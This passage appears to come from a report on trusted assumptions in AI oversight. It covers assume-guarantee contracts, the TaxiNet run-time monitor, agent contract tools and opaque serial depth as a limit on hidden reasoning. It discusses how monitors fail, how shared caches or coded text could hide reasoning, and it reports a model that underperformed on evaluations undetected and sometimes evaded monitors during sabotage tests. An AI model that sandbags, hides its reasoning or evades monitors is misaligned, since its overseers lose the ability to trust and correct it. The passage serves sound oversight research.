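with k as small as possible. Suppose a system must answer two kinds of request but can't answer both at once, and it assumes that they never arrive together. If they do arrive together once, plain implication allows the system to ignore all requests from then on. With k = 1, it may miss one request and must then carry on as normal. The count doesn't work for claims that something eventually happens, since it may always be too early to call them broken.

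A related approach, k-resilience (with a different k), requires the system to keep P true through up to k violations of A, provided the periods without violations are long enough for it to recover. Another approach hands control to a person when the system can no longer ensure P. The system must warn the person some number of steps before a possible failure, and it should avoid unnecessary warnings.

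Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches against four goals and found that none achieved all four. The goals were that a system should meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, do as well as possible when they don't, keep trying when success is uncertain, and help its environment keep the assumptions true.

For an overseer, graceful degradation is a way to reduce q, the probability of failure if the trusted fact is false. But the number of time steps a violation lasts is a poor guide to its harm. A brief violation of "no network" can do most of the damage a long one would, because an agent might need only a few seconds to send out a password or a copy of a model's weights. A measure for AI systems would have to reflect what the agent can do during the violation, which depends on its skills, its credentials and the other safeguards still working.

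### The safeguards as one part, the model as the other

We can apply the basic rule to oversight by letting M1 be the safeguards (the monitor, the permission system and the human reviewer) and M2 be the model together with the machine it runs on. A is the list of trusted facts, and P is the absence of serious harm. The coding agent's overseer checked the first premise in the 32 scenarios. The second premise is that the model and its machine never make any of the trusted facts false.

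The first premise fits AI oversight well because it covers every M2 that satisfies A, including a model actively trying to defeat the safeguards. An overseer who proves this premise doesn't have to trust the model's intentions beyond what A states.

The second premise is much harder to establish. Păsăreanu and colleagues studied a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images. They judged it infeasible to prove that the network satisfies the assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely enough. They instead use the assumption as a run-time monitor, a program that watches the network's output and reacts if it breaks the assumption. (The next section explains how they calculate the weakest assumption that works.) A language-model agent that can write and run arbitrary programs is even harder to describe than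 this network. A monitor also supports a weaker conclusion than a proof would, because it only ensures that violations of A are detected, which may happen too late.

The rule also depends on the two parts affecting each other only through a known interface. In Abadi and Lamport's notation, a process can't change its own inputs or reach the internal variables of another process, so the rule doesn't cover an agent that edits the monitor's code. According to Rushby, aircraft engineers handle this problem with partitioning. Programs that share a computer run as if each had its own machine, and they can interact only through channels that the engineers have configured. The configuration for one such system takes up many megabytes. Partitioning would make the rule applicable to an AI agent, but the overseer would then have to trust the partition too.

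Even the first premise may depend on assumptions that nobody has written down. Rushby analysed a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and shut down if their results differ. This design is known to fail if both make the same mistake. Rushby ran an automatic checker repeatedly, adding an assumption each time it found a failure, and identified three further conditions. In one case, both processors work correctly, but a faulty distributor sends them two different wrong inputs that happen to give the same result. Comparing the inputs as well as the results removes that case, but nothing in the pair protects against a distributor that sends the same wrong input to both. Two AI monitors that read the same falsified log would have the same weakness, however carefully their developers had tested each one.

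### Contracts for AI agents

Xiao and colleagues bring the method closest to everyday AI agents. Their tool, ContrAgent, sits between a language-model agent and the tools it calls, such as a function that issues refunds. A contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorizations and guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorized amount. If the service authorizes $42 and the agent proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call.

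ContrAgent's design avoids part of the problem with broken assumptions. A contract's assumption may mention only things the environment decides, such as tool results, user messages and permissions, while the agent's own tool calls can appear only in the guarantee. An agent could still influence its environment indirectly, for example by asking another agent to change a permission. When an assumption has permanently failed, the logic counts the contract as satisfied, but ContrAgent still blocks the event and reports which half of the contract failed.

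Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and health care, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured safety as the share of forbidden requests that did not go through, and success as the share of permitted tasks completed.

| Safeguard | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules written in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
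| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompted version's safety fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%, as one would expect from a triple that holds for any M2. These figures apply to rules that a program can check from the names, order and contents of tool calls. Harm in free-form text needs other safeguards. ContrAgent also relies on the surrounding software to report events faithfully, and Xiao and colleagues do not cover how to defend that channel. For the coding agent, the equivalent of faithful reporting is the trusted fact that nobody can alter the logs.

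Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single checkpoint is enough. They propose three layers, each of which guarantees what the next one assumes. In their example, a care robot is told to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intentions and the rules. The second checks whether the robot may operate in the current conditions, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements.

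Each guarantee holds only with some probability. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time when the layers before it have succeeded, all three succeed about 97% of the time. The paper argues for a design but reports no test of it. It lists an open problem of how contracts should degrade gracefully when conditions drift from those in which engineers certified them.

How firmly a contract holds also depends on what enforces it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of programs that call language models, grades constraints at three levels. A prompt-only constraint is an instruction that nothing verifies. With a code-checked constraint, the program tests each reply and rejects or repairs any that violate the constraint. With a capability-bound constraint, the component lacks the means to violate it, for instance because it never receives the necessary tool.

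For the coding agent, "no network" could be an instruction in the prompt, a filter that rejects network commands, or a machine with no network connection. With the instruction, the second premise depends on the model obeying it. The filter establishes the premise only if it recognizes every command that could open a connection. The disconnected machine establishes it for any model the developer might later install, as long as the overseer hasn't missed a connection.

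## Computing the weakest sufficient assumption: an aircraft taxiing system

Assume-guarantee reasoning doesn't specify how to choose the assumption. An overseer who guesses may assume too little, so that the safety proof fails, or too much, so that the assumption is harder to establish and more likely to be false. The best choice is the weakest assumption, meaning the least demanding condition on the rest of the system that still makes the guarantee hold. If engineers can model the system with a finite number of states, a computer can calculate this assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this in 2023 for an experimental system that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft.

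### The aircraft and its controller

The system keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet estimates from each camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. Păsăreanu's lecture gives its average errors as about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. A simple controller uses the estimate to command the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of straight ahead.

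To make the problem finite, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distance into three bands (left, centre and right) and the angle into three (pointing left, straight and right). The centre band extends 2.7 metres either side of the line. Combining the distance and angle bands gives nine possible positions, and the network's estimate is also one of these nine.

They first assumed that every estimate was correct and found no way for the aircraft to fail, so any failure had to involve a wrong estimate. They then left the camera and the network out of the model and let the estimates take any value at any time. This worst case covers bad weather, odd lighting and deliberately altered images, and the analysis requires no information about how the network works.

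### The algorithm

The method adapts an algorithm that Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer published in 2002. It has five steps.

1. Combine the model of the controller and the aircraft with the error condition. The result contains every state the two can reach, plus an error state for leaving the taxiway or turning too far.
2. Hide the events that the monitor can't see. A monitor on board receives the network's estimates but not the real position, so changes of position become unlabelled steps. If the aircraft can go from some state to the error state without another estimate in between, that state counts as an error too, because no later estimate could prevent the failure.
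3. Make the result deterministic. With some steps hidden, one sequence of estimates may leave the aircraft in any of several states. The algorithm merges these into a group, and if even one of them is an error, the whole group is.
4. Complete it. If the model never produces some sequence of estimates, the algorithm sends that sequence to an extra state where everything is allowed, since there is no reason to forbid it.
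5. Remove the error state and every transition into it. What remains is a list of the estimates that are permitted at each point, and this list is the assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that when the monitor has access to real positions as well as estimates, a camera and network keep the aircraft safe if and only if they satisfy the resulting assumption. A stricter assumption would rule out some safe networks, and a looser one would allow some unsafe ones.

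The assumption was much smaller than the model. The table shows results, computed on an ordinary laptop, for increasingly fine divisions of the distance from the line.

| Distance bands | States in the model | States in the assumption | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

The assumption is small because it only has to track the aircraft's position. With three bands there are nine positions, but the modelled aircraft can never be on the left pointing right, or on the right pointing left. That leaves seven, and the same way of counting gives the sizes of the larger assumptions in the table. The computing time rises much faster than the size of the assumption. Going from 51 bands to 101 multiplied the time by about 28. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that grouping estimates the controller treats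 alike could keep larger problems manageable.

### A rule that allows wrong estimates

Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing right. If it goes straight, it leaves the taxiway, and if it turns further right, it exceeds the permitted angle. Only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left in response to three of the nine estimates:

- right-hand band, pointing right (the correct estimate)
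- right-hand band, pointing straight
- centre band, pointing right

The algorithm's rule for this position requires the estimate to be one of these three. Two of them are wrong, but they do no harm because the controller gives the same command for all three.

Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images and published a model of its error rates that treats errors in distance and angle as independent. By those rates, the network identifies this position correctly 31% of the time and gives one of the three acceptable estimates 74% of the time. A tester who counted every wrong estimate as a failure would report a failure rate of 69% instead of 26%.

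A network that satisfies the rule for every position meets the whole assumption. Each rule concerns a single image, so developers can test a network on separate labelled images rather than long sequences. Păsăreanu and colleagues also propose using the rules as training targets, though they have not tried this. For an overseer, the rules replace the trusted fact "the network's estimates are correct" with a weaker one that is more likely to be true, "the network's mistakes don't cause a dangerous command".

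### Why a monitor that sees less must be stricter

The rule above refers to the aircraft's real position, which the system can't observe directly and uses a network to estimate. A monitor on board may therefore have to rely on the estimates alone, in which case it can allow an estimate only if the resulting command is safe in every position the aircraft might be in.

For example, suppose the aircraft is pointing straight and could be in the centre or the right-hand band. A right turn is safe from the centre, but from the right-hand band it takes the aircraft off the taxiway. A monitor with access to the aircraft's position would forbid the turn only from the right-hand band, but without that information it has to forbid the turn from both. If the aircraft might be on the right pointing right or on the left pointing left, no command is safe in both positions, and the monitor has to stop the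 aircraft immediately.

In the TaxiNet model, the monitor loses no information by receiving only estimates. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight, and each command has exactly one result. The estimates determine the commands, which determine the position, so the monitor can calculate where the aircraft is by dead reckoning. An earlier version of the paper by Păsăreanu and colleagues allowed a range of starting positions. A monitor that wasn't given the actual starting position would have to account for all of them.

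### How often the monitor stops the aircraft

Because Păsăreanu and colleagues could not prove that the network satisfies the assumption, they enforce it with a run-time monitor that checks each estimate before the controller acts on it. If the assumption rules out an estimate, the monitor puts the system into a safe state, for example by handing control to a pilot. An automatic checker confirmed that the modelled aircraft never breaks either safety requirement while the monitor is running.

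The monitor's drawback is that it interrupts operation. The following table lists the seven positions the aircraft can reach and the chance of a forbidden estimate in each, calculated from the published error rates.

| Real position | Commands that would fail | Estimates allowed (of 9) | Chance of a forbidden estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | None | 9 | 0% |
| Centre, pointing left | Left | 6 | 0.2% |
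| Centre, pointing right | Right | 6 | 10% |
| Left, straight | Left | 6 | 1.4% |
| Left, pointing left | Left, straight | 3 | 2.9% |
| Right, straight | Right | 6 | 12% |
| Right, pointing right | Right, straight | 3 | 26% |

An aircraft in the ideal position can't trigger the monitor immediately. But about 30% of the time, the network estimates that an aircraft pointing straight is pointing left. The controller then usually turns right, which takes the aircraft from the ideal position to the worst one in the table. At these rates, the monitor would stop about half of all runs within the first ten estimates. Each stop would be necessary, because in this model every forbidden estimate would otherwise cause a failure at the next command.

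Păsăreanu and colleagues compared two versions of the network. For both, the chance that the monitor has stopped the aircraft approaches 1 as the run gets longer, but this chance rises much more slowly for the more accurate version. Any network that keeps making occasional dangerous errors will eventually trigger the monitor, so the useful figure is the chance of a stop during a run of realistic length.

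The approach also works only when it is safe to stop. A taxiing aircraft can usually brake and wait, but an aircraft about to land can't.

### The models are trusted too

The proof covers models of the controller and the aircraft, so an overseer has to trust that these models match the real systems. Suppose, for example, that a gust of wind pushes the aircraft from the centre to the right-hand band and leaves it pointing right. The monitor's dead reckoning still places the aircraft in the centre, where it allows every estimate. If the network then wrongly reports "centre, straight", the monitor accepts the estimate and the aircraft drives off the taxiway.

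Even copying the controller into the model can introduce mistakes. The paper's listing appears to contain one. It gives the command to go straight for the estimate "left, straight" instead of "centre, straight", which has no command. The published assumption is sensible for both estimates, so the tool presumably analysed a correct version.

### Later work on the same system

The error rates hide large differences between conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images by lighting. The network judged the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case risk of straying too far from the line over 40 time steps, given at least a 90% chance of starting in the centre and pointing straight. The risk was 3%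 in bright light, 55% in the dark and 31% with all the images pooled. An overseer who relied on the pooled figure would overstate the risk in daylight tenfold and understate it by almost half in the dark. (Their model divides up the taxiway differently, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table above.)

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's uncertainty instead of treating every estimate as arbitrary. It replaces the single estimate with a set of positions intended to contain the real one with a chosen probability. A shield then permits only commands that are safe from every position in the set. The model of the aircraft's motion also includes chance, so wind can make the aircraft turn when it is commanded to go straight. The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that stood in for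 the aircraft. Raising the chosen probability made failures rarer, but it also made the sets larger, and the shield more often had no safe command to offer.

The stated probability applies only if the data used to calibrate the sets match real use. The shield makes this difficult because it changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which images the camera captures. Scarbro and colleagues describe a way to collect new data with the shield running, but leave testing it to future work.

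*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) allows for errors in the measured rates by using a range for each rate. Its shield tracks every belief about the aircraft's position consistent with those ranges. In 20-step TaxiNet runs, with each shield set to minimize failures, 25.5% of runs with this shield ended in failure, and in another 21.5% it blocked every command. With a shield that treated the measured rates as exact, 35.5% of runs ended in failure, and in another 15.5% the shield blocked every command. An older type of shield, which considers only whether a position is possible and not how likely it is, blocked almost every run from the first step.

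The formal guarantee weakens quickly over time. Even at the strictest setting tested, which requires 95% confidence that each command is safe, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is only about 36% (0.95^20). The guarantee also assumes that the model of the aircraft's motion is exact.

A different approach is to model the camera and include it in the proof. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a small image generator to produce the image a camera would see from a given position under a range of physical conditions, such as different lighting. A verifier can then check a controller against every image the generator could produce within that range. On an emergency-braking problem with colour images, the method gave a definite answer, safe or unsafe, for over 80% of the possible starting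 states. Akinwande and colleagues note that the guarantee carries over to the real system only to the extent that the generated images resemble real ones. The overseer must trust that they do, but no longer has to assume anything about the network's estimates.

### Applying the method to a language-model agent

Păsăreanu's lecture lists assumptions for language models as a topic for future work. To repeat the calculation for an agent, an overseer would need a finite list of the events through which the agent affects its environment, a model of what each event does, a definition of harm in terms of those events, and a safe way to respond to a forbidden event.

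For the coding agent, suppose the harm is a password leaving the machine. A tiny model could record whether the agent has read the password and whether a network connection is open. The possible events are reading the password, opening or closing the connection, and sending data. The algorithm would forbid sending data only when the connection is open and the agent has read the password. This assumption is weaker than "no network", so the agent could use the network until it read the password.

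If the monitor can't see which files the agent reads, it must assume the agent may have already read the password. It would then have to forbid all sending, for the same reason that a monitor has to forbid more turns when the aircraft's position is uncertain.

This model leaves out most of what a coding agent can do. For example, the agent might write the password into a file that somebody else later uploads. TaxiNet's controller has only three commands, and engineers understand how an aircraft responds to them. Nobody has a comparably complete model of what a coding agent's programs can do to a real machine. An algorithm that worked from an incomplete model would find the weakest assumption for that model rather than for the real system.

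Existing agent tools provide some of the other parts. ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' contract tool, turns each tool call into a set of yes/no facts, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or exceeded a spending limit. It then compiles each contract into a finite-state checker, the same kind of object as the seven-state TaxiNet assumption. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which lets developers write rules about the order of an agent's actions and stops the model from generating actions that would break them. In benchmark tests, agents using it followed the rules 100% of the time and caused no harm.

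In both cases, the rules come from people or written policies. Unlike the TaxiNet algorithm, neither tool calculates which rules would be enough to prevent a given harm. An agent could follow every rule and still cause harm that the rule writers did not foresee.

*ProbGuard* (2025) is a closer parallel to the TaxiNet error rates. It uses records of past runs to estimate how likely an agent is to move between expert-defined states, and raises an alert when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. Like the image data, the records have to be representative. If the agent behaved differently in real use than in the records, the estimates would be unreliable, much as they were for TaxiNet when the images changed from bright to dark.

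Some failures may not fit the method. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) found that a check before execution can turn a single prohibition into an exact guarantee, but that some failures of reasoning cannot be expressed as rules about events. For example, a monitor can block an unapproved payment because the payment is a visible event. But if an agent gives a user subtly bad advice, the event is an ordinary message, so the algorithm has no error state to work backwards from.

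## Facts about a model's architecture: how much reasoning can stay unwritten

An overseer is more likely to catch subtly bad advice if it can read the agent's reasoning. Most frontier models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. One of the eight questions about the coding agent was whether it can reason at length without leaving readable text. If the overseer could trust that the agent can't, the 32 remaining scenarios would fall to 16.

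The structure of most language models gives some support for this. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, states that standard architectures cannot reason at length without the chain of thought. The Forum thinks it plausible that reading the chain of thought works as a safeguard only because of this limit, and advises developers to prefer architectures that have it, all else being equal.

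### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs a forward pass, which sends numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can also use numbers calculated for earlier tokens and stored in a key-value cache, but the tenth layer, for example, can use only what the ninth layer produced for those tokens. Information therefore moves up the stack or across to later tokens, never down. It can get from the top layer back to the bottom only through the chosen token, which becomes input to the next pass.

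Suppose a model has 50 layers, each layer can do one step of a task, and the task has 500 steps that each depend on the one before. The model can't finish in one pass, so it has to write down intermediate results. Writing meaningless filler would give it more room for parallel work, but no unwritten chain could be longer than 50 steps.

### Counting the steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) makes this argument quantitative. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something readable. The definition is based on circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, rather than a count of layers, because people disagree about what counts as a layer and some layers do more computation than others.

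A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations. Two kinds of operation count as one step: combining two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, and applying a simple function to one number, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. Operations that can happen at the same time add nothing to the depth. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on. The depth of a network f is

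Depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits C that compute f, of the longest path through C.

The number of operations in C can grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters in the network. Without this limit, an enormous lookup table could replace almost any calculation and make it look shallow.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. The first layer multiplies the input and applies a function, which takes two steps. The second multiplies (one step), adds four numbers (two) and applies a function (one). The output multiplies and adds, which takes three more steps, for a total of nine.

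A language model's forward passes can be treated as one large circuit with readable points marked along it. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next. Each token of text is a readable point, so the count starts again at every token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens runs 10,000 passes in sequence, but its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass.

"Readable" has no formal definition, and the result depends heavily on which one is chosen. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the marked points alone. They also suggest looking at what training rewarded. Models first learn to imitate human writing, which gives their words ordinary meanings. Later training rewards chains of thought that lead to correct answers, whether or not people can follow them. The researchers think this later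 training has had less influence than imitation so far, but that much more of it could change that.

### Bounds for real models

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The researchers' algorithm adds up the steps along every path from one readable point to the next and takes the largest total. This bound can overestimate the true depth but not underestimate it, which makes it safe for an overseer to use. The table gives their hand-calculated bounds for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, at the longest text each model accepts.

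| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Steps added when the text doubles in length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 20 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text barely affects the depth. Calculating a bound by hand can take several hours, so the researchers also published a program that calculates one from a model's code in seconds. Its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand.

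Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the program to compare two designs. In a dense model such as Gemma 3, every parameter takes part in processing every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, and only a few run for each token. The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a test mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active at a time, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has a similar number of active parameters. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are likely to be shallower. But this is a single comparison, and the test design had 28 layers while Gemma 3 12B has 48. They also evaluated the test design on much shorter texts, but by the formula for Gemma 3 12B, that accounts for only about 130 steps of the gap.

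A bound on a model's depth lets the overseer exclude a scenario only if the overseer also has trusted knowledge that the harm in question requires more unwritten steps than the model has. Nobody has a reliable way to establish that second fact. Complexity theorists believe that some problems, including a standard planning problem, can be solved in a reasonable number of steps but not by very shallow circuits. But those results describe how depth must grow as problems get larger, so the overseer can't use them to determine whether a plan to disable a monitor takes 5,000 steps or 50,000.

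### Redwood Research's version

In September 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own version of the measure. Redwood wanted a number that a company could calculate from a model's design and training plan alone, before training it. Tests of how readable the reasoning is need a finished model, and people can dispute which tests to use.

Redwood Research therefore replaced the judgement about readability with a rule about origins. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

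- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- It outputs only tokens whose meanings come from that early training, so invented symbols and blends of several tokens don't qualify.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, such as a coded copy of its internal numbers.

Under this rule, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish. Redwood Research accepts this because it wants to distinguish today's models from designs that reason without text at all, and it recommends tracking readability separately.

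Redwood Research also counted any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single step, which lowered the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. Figures are comparable only if the same method produced them, so Redwood Research suggests that companies with secret designs report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

For a standard transformer, the new measure comes to roughly

layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17),

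with each logarithm rounded up, where width is the number of values the model keeps for each token. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of a million tokens has a depth of about 8,900. The following table shows how other designs would change that figure.

| Design | Opaque depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 8,900 |
| Same layers run four times before each token | 35,600 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps that feed internal numbers back to the first layer instead of text | 8,900,000 |
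| Unreadable memory that the model keeps and rewrites between tasks | No fixed limit |

Redwood Research found no open model with a written chain of thought that exceeded 17,000. It expects the depth of standard models to grow by about 22% a year if recent trends continue. Running the layers twice would double the depth, which would otherwise take three or four years at that rate.

A high depth can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, has an unusually high depth largely because each layer does two rounds of repeatedly rescaling a small table of 16 numbers. Redwood Research says this rescaling can't support dangerous reasoning and calls the result a flaw in its definition of depth. Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, also has a high depth, but because it carries some information from token to token in an unreadable running state. Redwood Research finds this somewhat concerning.

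### What the bound leaves on the list

A model with low opaque serial depth can still do short hidden reasoning, and a single pass can achieve a lot. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on tasks it had to do without a chain of thought. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The paper estimated that Astra's was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because the tests had become too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. Astra improved most clearly on tasks that need steps in sequence.

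A model can get better at unwritten reasoning without getting deeper. Redwood Research points out that developers can train a model to do several formerly written steps in one pass. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reports that better early training makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. An overseer who measured a model's depth correctly but never retested the model could therefore misjudge how much it can do without writing its reasoning down.

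The text can also misstate the reasoning. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is consistent with earlier tests that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, in which models struggled to hide what they were doing when they had to write out their reasoning to do a task well. But the researchers add that transformers can in theory hide reasoning undetectably in text, and they expect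 that training models to do so would eventually succeed.

Redwood Research describes a check for hidden codes in which a second program rewrites the chain of thought after every few steps, keeping the plain meaning but changing the wording. If the model performs just as well, it probably doesn't depend on information hidden in the choice of words. A model that used such a code only for one rare, serious act could still pass.

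Some harms need few steps in sequence. The coding agent could send a password out with a single command, or insert a security flaw that it memorised in training. It could follow a long plan that somebody else wrote on a web page. It could also write a short program that does millions of steps. Redwood Research doesn't count a computer that the model uses as part of the AI system, so those steps add nothing to the depth. The overseer would have to read the program and its output as well as the chain of thought, and would need to know that the record is genuine. (A later section covers tests in which models altered their transcripts.)

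### Loops and shared caches

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. It does the computation of a 44-layer model but stores the weights of only 22 layers. This roughly doubles the depth, but the depth is still limited because each pass has its own cache. Each pass for a new token uses only the cache from the same pass for earlier tokens, so information still can't move from a later layer to an earlier one except through text.

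During the 2026 debate over Astra, critics argued that a limit on loops per token might not limit unwritten reasoning if the passes share a cache. Suppose a model makes four passes per token but saves memory by keeping only two sets of cached numbers. The third pass overwrites what the first one stored, and the fourth overwrites the second. When the model starts its first pass on the next token, it can read the results of the previous token's third pass, continue from there for two more passes, and store the new result for the following token. Each token then adds about two passes to an unbroken chain. After 1,000 tokens the chain is about 2,000 passes long, although no token received more than four passes and the written tokens could be filler. Huginn, an experimental looped model from 2025, can share its cache in this way.

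The argument shows that the number of loops per token is not reassuring on its own. It doesn't undermine opaque serial depth as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it, because the cached numbers are not readable and the measure therefore counts the full length of a path through them. For the shared-cache model, a correct calculation would give a depth that grows in proportion to the length of the text, as they find for older recurrent networks. Multiplying the depth of one pass by four would miss this growth.

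There is also some evidence that sharing the cache between passes makes a model perform worse. According to Raschka, Nanbeige's developers tried it, which halved the cache's size, but they released the version with separate caches, which performed better. That was one small model, and the memory saving would be worth more to a company running a large one. Even if a model has a path that makes long hidden reasoning possible, it may not learn to use it in training.

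Sharing between agents is harder to detect with this measure. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that agents could communicate unreadably by exchanging parts of their caches, while the depth rises only slightly. If each layer of one agent reads only from the layer below in another, information still moves only upward, so the longest path hardly changes. An overseer who relies on an agent having no contact with other agents would need to rule out this channel separately.

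Looping also makes a model's depth a setting that can change after training. Whoever runs Huginn can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops for the same trained model, so a bound calculated at eight loops would no longer hold if someone raised the number.

### What developers have disclosed

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers criticised the story, saying the company had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. Several outside experts told Kahn they were worried less about Astra than that other companies might copy the method and take it further.

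The most specific disclosure is Pachocki's statement, quoted by Raschka, that the "depth of the computation graph" of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka notes that this doesn't confirm looping, since a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit. GPT-4 is also a closed model, so outsiders can't calculate an actual depth from the ratio. The statement doesn't specify how OpenAI counted depth, whether the figure covers one token or a whole run, or whether any passes share a cache. One reason to doubt that Astra has a shared cache is that the statement would then be badly misleading, but this argument relies on a generous reading of one sentence. Pachocki promised more details about the architecture, but the essay published three days after Astra's release doesn't give them.

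OpenAI has been more open about the result, stating that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't connect this to the model's design. Pachocki says the decline in monitoring doesn't depend on changes in architecture. He attributes it partly to models' growing skill at manipulating their own reasoning and to their use in settings where developers have to supervise more of what they write. Raschka also doubts that looping is the cause, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so writes less. Redwood Research, however, considers the public evidence consistent with depth being a significant cause. It thinks OpenAI's earlier models may have been no deeper than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

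Even less is known about other closed models. Redwood Research doesn't know the depth of any of them, though it would be surprised if one exceeded about 34,000, twice the highest figure for an open model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish and found that none covers all four indicators it recommends. Even a full set wouldn't reveal a model's depth, because the indicators concern the quality of the written reasoning and how well monitors work. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice requires developers to file a report on monitorability with the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models.

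Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes, and have outsiders verify the reports. The outsiders wouldn't need to see the designs. Interviewing employees could be enough, if employees could also tell the outsiders in confidence about false statements.

Without such reports, how far the coding agent's overseer can rely on this fact depends on whether the agent's model is open or closed. If it is open, the overseer can calculate a bound from the published code and check that the deployed version matches that code. If it is closed, the overseer can only rely on what the supplier says, so it is safer to keep the 16 scenarios with long unwritten reasoning on the list of those to check.

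## Facts about what a model can do: inability arguments and tests that presume hostility

A language model's design limits how long it can reason without writing, but developers can't tell from the design whether the model can break into a computer or mislead a reviewer, so they test it. If it fails, they may conclude that it lacks the ability. A safety argument based on that conclusion is called an inability argument. Two of the eight questions about the coding agent concern abilities: whether it can tell a test from real use, and whether it has a dangerous skill. An overseer who could trust that both answers are no would have to check only 8 of the 32 remaining scenarios.

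Developers can also assume a model has the worst intentions and test whether their safeguards would stop it. This test, called a control evaluation, doesn't require the overseer to trust the model's goals, but its result still depends on facts about what the model knows and can do.

### Harm that needs two abilities

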